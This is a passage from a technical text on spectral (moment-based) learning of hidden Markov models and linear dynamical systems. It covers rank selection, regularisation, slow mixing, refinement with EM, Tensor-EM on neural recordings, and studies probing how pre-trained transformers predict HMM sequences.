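The state can drift further from the valid range with each update, even if the predictions are corrected. Dai and colleagues credit Ma and Rodu with making the method more practical by projecting the state after every update. The theorems of Hsu and colleagues don't cover this repair, because changing the state affects all later predictions. Projecting the state onto a convex set that contains the true state cannot increase the straight-line distance between the two states, but the exact set of valid states depends on $O$, which the learner does not know.

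### Small singular values and the wrong rank

If models fitted to two halves of the data make very different predictions, the learner has probably divided by a singular value that is mostly noise. In that case, the chosen number of states is too high for the amount of data, even if it is the true number.

A threshold can choose the number of states and keep the guarantee. With $N$ independent triples, the error in $P_{21}$ is below

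$$e=\frac{1+\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)}}{\sqrt N}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$, and no singular value moves by more than the size of the error. Singular values that should be zero therefore stay below $e$. If $\sigma_m(P_{21})$ is above $2e$, its estimate stays above $e$, so counting the values above $e$ gives exactly $m$. At $\delta=0.05$, the worked HMM example with outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 needs about 2,500 triples to pass this test. The version with outputs of 0.6 and 0.5 needs about 5.3 million, and with less data the rule may return a single state.

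How much a wrong rank matters depends on the task. Rabusseau and colleagues tested the effect of a wrong rank on a linear second-order network with two hidden units, which adds up the differences between two inputs. The outputs had noise of variance 1. The estimates still converged to the target when the rank was too high, though they needed more data, but none of the methods learned the function when the rank was too low.

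Regularisation is an alternative to discarding a small singular value. In the earlier example, a singular value of 0.004 with an error of 0.001 in either direction had a reciprocal anywhere between 200 and 333. Replacing the reciprocal $1/s$ with $s/(s^2+\lambda^2)$ and setting $\lambda=0.004$ gives a value between 120 and 125, which is more stable but only about half the correct value of 250. The estimate remains consistent if $\lambda$ shrinks to zero as the data grow, although the finite-sample theorem no longer applies as stated. Dai and colleagues expect suitable regularisation to solve the problem, as it does in ridge regression, but they knew of no work that shows how.

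### Rare symbols and binned measurements

If the forecasts become erratic after a particular symbol, the learner may have seen that symbol too rarely to estimate its matrix $B_x$ well. A symbol with frequency 0.1% appears in the middle of only about 10 of 10,000 triples. With ten states, the learner has to estimate the 100 entries of $B_x$ from those 10 triples.

Merging rare symbols into one class solves this without losing the guarantee. The merged sequence still comes from an HMM with the same $T$, and its observation matrix is $O$ with the rows of the merged symbols added together. The theorems apply as long as this new matrix still has rank $m$. The model predicts only the class, not the symbols within it. Dividing the class probability among its members in proportion to their overall frequencies is reasonable, but the theorems do not cover it. Projecting the middle symbol, as Foster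 and colleagues do, reduces the number of estimates without merging symbols.

Sorting real-valued measurements into bins has a similar effect on the model. Mattfeld added Gaussian noise to the symbols of two-state HMMs and sorted the results into bins with equal numbers of observations. The error in $T$ fell with more data, but the error in $O$ hardly did. This is expected, because binning leaves the hidden chain unchanged, but the bin boundaries need not match the original symbols. The estimate of $O$ therefore describes the bins rather than the symbols, however much data is used. Mattfeld suggests using more bins and recording their boundaries.

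### Slow mixing

In one long sequence, slow mixing shows up as moments that differ between the first and second half by much more than $1/\sqrt N$. For a two-state chain, the variance of an average that depends on the hidden state is larger than for independent draws by a factor of about

$$\frac{1+\lambda_2}{1-\lambda_2},$$

where $\lambda_2$ is the second eigenvalue of $T$. This is 3 for $\lambda_2=0.5$ and 199 for $\lambda_2=0.99$. A sequence of 100,000 steps from the slower chain is therefore worth only about 500 independent draws.

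The algorithm needs no repair, and the single-sequence version of the theorem still applies if the sequence is long enough, but the error estimates must change because the threshold $e$ assumes independent triples. A learner can cut the sequence into blocks that are long compared with the chain's memory, compute the moments in each block, and use the variation between blocks to estimate the error. Several shorter sequences from separate starts are often better than one long one. For linear systems with an eigenvalue of 1, a longer sequence may not help, and the learner has to transform the outputs first, as Bakshi and colleagues do.

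### Data that no small model fits

If the singular values decrease without a clear drop and the held-out error keeps falling as the rank grows, the data may have no small linear model. The fitted model may still be useful, and comparing it with simple baselines shows whether it is.

Li and colleagues fitted a linear second-order network with ten states to hourly wind speeds from a Dutch weather station. They used the previous six hours to predict the next hour's speed, and fed predictions back in to forecast further ahead. The table shows the root mean squared error on later data. "Persistence" predicts that the wind will not change, and ARIMA is a standard linear time-series model.

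| Method | One hour ahead | Three hours ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral | 0.573 | 0.868 |
| Spectral, then gradient descent | 0.519 | 0.854 |
| Persistence | 0.508 | 0.893 |
| ARIMA | 0.496 | 0.882 |
| Regression automaton | 0.500 | 0.872 |
| Recurrent neural network | 0.606 | 1.002 |

The spectral model was less accurate than predicting no change one hour ahead, and refining it with gradient descent closed most of the gap. The refined model was the most accurate three hours ahead, and its advantage was larger at six hours. A spectral model can therefore predict poorly at the shortest horizon and still capture something useful about longer ones.

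When the mismatch is small, the guarantee of Hsu and colleagues still holds, with the mismatch added to the error. When it is large, one can raise the rank or use a richer model. *Sequence Modeling with Spectral Mean Flows* (Kim, Beier and colleagues, 2025) keeps the linear operators of an HMM but represents them with neural networks, which allows nonlinear dynamics and real-valued data. The method is competitive with other neural models on several time-series data sets. It trains the networks by gradient descent, so the guarantees for moment methods do not apply.

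### Why moment estimates can waste data

Even when every assumption holds, a moment estimate may need much more data than maximum likelihood. A small linear system shows why. Let

$$x_t=w_t+\theta w_{t-1},$$

where the $w_t$ are independent Gaussian disturbances and the hidden state is the previous disturbance. The correlation between neighbouring observations is $r=\theta/(1+\theta^2)$, so a learner can measure $r$ and solve for $\theta$. In large samples, the variances of the two estimates are

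$$\frac{1+\theta^2+4\theta^4+\theta^6+\theta^8}{N(1-\theta^2)^2}\ \text{ for moments},\qquad \frac{1-\theta^2}{N}\ \text{ for maximum likelihood}.$$

At $\theta=0.5$, the moment estimate needs 3.6 times as much data for the same accuracy. At $\theta=0.9$, it needs nearly 800 times as much.

The moment estimate uses only neighbouring pairs. Observations further apart are uncorrelated whatever the value of $\theta$, so any correlation measured between them is sampling error. This error is related to the error in $r$, and the likelihood uses it to correct $r$. The moment equation also has no solution when the measured $r$ exceeds 0.5, which happens in about a third of samples of length 10,000 when $\theta=0.9$.

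The same thing happens in an HMM. The algorithm of Hsu and colleagues matches frequencies of pairs and triples, whereas the likelihood also depends on longer patterns and gives less weight to noisier quantities. Under the usual regularity conditions, no well-behaved estimator has a smaller variance than maximum likelihood in large samples. But the maximum is hard to find, so a common compromise is to start from a spectral estimate and improve it by local search.

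### Combining a spectral start with local search

Baum–Welch needs $T$, $O$ and $\pi$, so it cannot start from operators in an unknown basis. The learner has to recover the parameters first, for example by tensor decomposition, and make them valid probabilities. It should replace negative entries with small positive numbers rather than zero, because Baum–Welch re-estimates each transition probability from the transition's expected count. A transition with probability zero has an expected count of zero, so its probability stays at zero in every later iteration.

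Theory supports refining a moment estimate by maximizing the likelihood in a few cases. Le Cam proved that, in well-behaved models, a single Newton step on the log-likelihood from an estimate whose error shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$ gives the accuracy of maximum likelihood in large samples. The result gives no bound on how large the sample must be. For HMMs, a consistent moment estimate will, with enough data, be close enough to the true parameters for the local convergence theorem of Yang and colleagues to apply to Baum–Welch.

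The theory is more complete for mixtures of linear regressions, where each data point follows one of several unknown lines. Gong and Saxena (2025) explain in *Learning Mixtures of Linear Dynamical Systems via Hybrid Tensor-EM Method* that earlier work showed tensor decomposition gives a starting estimate close enough for local search to reach the best solution. That search assigns each point to the line that fits it best, refits the lines, and repeats.

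Outside these cases, refinement can make a good estimate worse, for instance by overfitting. The learner can protect the guarantee by keeping both the original and refined models and choosing the one with the lower loss on held-out data. With 10,000 independent held-out sequences and a loss between 0 and 1, the chosen model's expected loss is at most 0.03 above that of the better model, with 95% confidence, whatever the refinement method.

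### Experiments with refinement

Rabusseau and colleagues tested refinement by gradient descent on two artificial tasks. One was to learn a random linear second-order network with five units, three inputs and two outputs, and the other was to add up differences. The training sequences had 2, 4 or 5 steps, with 20 to 20,000 examples of each length, and the test sequences had 6 steps.

With enough data, all versions of the spectral method approached the target function, even with noisy outputs. Refining the spectral estimate by gradient descent almost always improved it significantly, especially with noise. Gradient descent from random weights never found a good linear second-order network. An LSTM with 20 units did well on the addition task but poorly on the random network. The refined spectral model matched or beat the LSTM on both, though both targets belonged to the class that the spectral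 method assumes.

The spectral step was not always reliable either. The versions that repeatedly project onto low-rank tables sometimes returned wildly wrong models because of numerical instability. As a simple safeguard, Rabusseau and colleagues replaced a model with the zero function whenever its training error was higher than that of the zero function.

Downey and others used the same strategy for predictive state recurrent networks in 2017. They learned a predictive state representation with a spectral algorithm and used it as the starting point for gradient training. Rabusseau and colleagues describe these networks as closely related to second-order recurrent networks, but note that the approach has no theoretical guarantee.

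Evidence comparing moment methods with EM is more mixed. Mattfeld compared them on an HMM with two states and three symbols. With 1,000 triples, Baum–Welch from a random start took over a thousand times as long as the spectral method, and its estimates were not very accurate. Starting it from the spectral estimate brought no improvement. But Mattfeld ran only three rounds of Baum–Welch on ten data sets, so the comparison is a better test of speed than of final accuracy.

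The results for models of sentence structure are more favourable to moment-based methods. *Experiments With Spectral Learning of Latent-Variable PCFGs* (2013) studied grammars whose categories have hidden subtypes. The spectral algorithm matched EM's accuracy and was about ten times as efficient, although this took several additional practical steps. *Methods of Moments for Learning Stochastic Languages* (Balle, Hamilton and Pineau, 2014) also emphasised implementation. It described three moment-based methods in common terms and compared them on real and synthetic data.

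### Tensor-EM for mixtures of linear systems

Gong and Saxena apply the combination to recordings of brain activity from many short trials. They assume that each trial comes from one of $K$ unknown linear dynamical systems, so the algorithm has to find the systems and assign each trial to one of them.

It first treats each output as a linear function of the last $L$ inputs, which turns the problem into a mixture of regressions. To avoid overlapping inputs, it uses only every $L$-th time step. Averages of squared and cubed outputs, multiplied by suitable polynomials in the inputs, give

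$$M_2=\sum_k p_k\,\beta_k\otimes\beta_k,\qquad M_3=\sum_k p_k\,\beta_k\otimes\beta_k\otimes\beta_k,$$

where $p_k$ is the share of trials from system $k$ and $\beta_k$ contains its scaled responses. Whitening and tensor decomposition recover the responses, and the Ho–Kalman procedure turns them into matrices. EM then refines everything, using the Kalman filter to compute how likely each system is to have produced each trial. The moments do not reveal the noise levels, so the algorithm takes its starting values for these from the residuals.

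The printed decomposition algorithm contains a small mistake. After whitening, the coefficient it computes for each component is $1/\sqrt{p_k}$, not $p_k$. For a system that produced a quarter of the trials, the coefficient would be 2, which the user has to square and invert to get 0.25.

In the first simulation, with three systems of two hidden dimensions each, Gong and Saxena compared two ways of decomposing the tensor. The power method finds components one at a time, while the other method looks for a single rotation that makes several slices of the tensor nearly diagonal at once. The rotation method was more accurate in 91% of the combinations of trial number and trial length.

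The harder simulation had six systems with three hidden dimensions, two inputs and two outputs. Tensor-EM had the lowest errors in the responses and in the shares $p_k$. EM from random starts was the least accurate, varied greatly between runs and needed many more rounds. On the combined error of $A$, $B$ and $C$, Tensor-EM was only about as good as the tensor method alone, but this measure is less informative because it depends on the choice of basis.

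The first neural data set came from a monkey that moved its hand from the centre of a display towards one of eight targets. Gong and Saxena reduced the activity of 65 neurons in the somatosensory cortex to six dimensions and used hand velocity as the input. A model with three systems, each covering a group of movement directions, performed best on the validation data. Tensor-EM was not given the directions, but its grouping of the trials was almost the same as the one obtained by fitting a separate linear system to each direction and clustering the results. EM from random starts matched this reference grouping less closely.

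The second data set, from the premotor cortex, contained reaches in all directions. The selected model had four systems, which again specialised in different directions. Nobody knows the true systems in either experiment, so these results show that the groups are plausible and stable, but not that the parameters are correct.

The theory does not fill this gap. The tensor stage has a finite-sample guarantee when it uses the power method, but Gong and Saxena leave guarantees for the combined method to future work. The moment formulas above also assume independent Gaussian inputs, whereas hand velocity changes smoothly during a reach. The success on neural data is therefore experimental evidence that the combined method works and that its EM stage can correct an imperfect start.

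### Transformers that predict HMM data

A pre-trained transformer can also act as the learner, with the sequence as its prompt. In June 2025, Dai and colleagues tested open Qwen and Llama language models this way on 234 HMMs with 2 to 64 states and symbols. They generated 4,096 sequences of 2,048 symbols from each HMM.

The predictions approached the best possible accuracy when the chain mixed quickly and its transitions and outputs were fairly predictable. When mixing was slow and outputs were very random, they converged late or not at all within the available length. The language models generally outperformed spectral learning and Baum–Welch across the HMMs tested. They also outperformed $n$-grams and two neural networks trained from scratch. The results for those two networks are averages over only 16 sequences, so they are less certain.

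The method also worked on some real data. In a task where seven mice reported the side of a visual stimulus, the language model predicted 86.2% of choices after more than 1,000 trials of context. An HMM-based model designed by neuroscientists had reached 82.2%. On a harder task, where rats tracked changing reward probabilities, longer context helped only slightly, and a specialised model did much better than the language model.

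The suggestion that these models do something like spectral learning rests on similar trends in the errors. But longer sequences, faster mixing and more informative outputs make learning easier for almost any sensible method, and some of these factors also affect a predictor that knows the true parameters. With the HMM's randomness held fixed, the number of states did not affect how quickly the language models converged, although the spectral bound grows with the number of states. The bound may be loose, so this difference does not rule out spectral learning.

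Accuracy is especially weak evidence of how a predictor works when the HMM forgets its past quickly. Dai and colleagues found that on fast-mixing chains, a predictor that had the true parameters but saw only the latest symbol came close to the best accuracy. A method that tracks a hidden state can therefore have nearly the same error curve as one that looks at a short window.

### Looking inside the transformer

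In July 2026, *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* tested the mechanism more directly. It compared the full predicted distributions of language models with those of known algorithms, on HMMs with four states and up to 4,096 symbols of context. This is a stricter test than comparing accuracy, since two methods can be right equally often and still make different predictions. Three candidates remained: spectral learning and two "soft $n$-grams", one a linear function of the last few symbols and the other a function of their combinations.

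The researchers then examined the internal activity of Qwen-3-1.7B, which has 28 layers. At each layer, they kept the main directions in which the activity varied and used linear regression on them to predict a quantity that each candidate algorithm computes, such as its current state. Successful regression shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it. To test whether it does, they ran the model on one sequence, replaced part of its activity with values derived from another sequence, and checked whether the model's prediction changed accordingly.

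The two tests often disagreed. In an HMM with slow mixing and noisy outputs, the true belief about the hidden state was easy to read from the first three layers, but even replacing all of the activity in those layers at the current position did not steer the prediction. In another model, OLMo-2-1B, the belief was readable but the replacement failed throughout.

Simple pair statistics gave a similar result. They were easy to read from Qwen's activity in both types of HMM the study compared. Changing them affected predictions when mixing was fast and each symbol nearly revealed the state, but had almost no effect when mixing was slow and the outputs were noisy. In the slow case, changing the soft $n$-gram quantities, which used a four-symbol window, clearly affected predictions more than changing the spectral ones. The model's accuracy also matched the $n$-gram predictor's from position 64,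 while the spectral predictor was still less accurate at position 4,096.

The study concludes that these models use something like a short-window predictor fitted by gradient descent, even where a longer memory would give better predictions. Its evidence is much stronger than similar error curves, but the comparison between candidates is not entirely even. For the soft $n$-gram, the study tests the prediction for the next symbol before conversion to probabilities, while for spectral learning it tests a hidden vector that must still pass through further matrices to produce a prediction. Changing the soft $n$-gram's prediction may steer the output more easily simply because it is closer to the output.

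The results also come from small artificial alphabets, and linear regression can miss information that the model stores nonlinearly. A further test would use pairs of histories that end in the same symbols but imply different hidden states because of earlier symbols. A predictor that applies a fixed rule to a short window must give the same prediction for both, while one that tracks the state should give different predictions. A language model also learns its rule from the earlier symbols, so the two histories would need nearly the same overall statistics.
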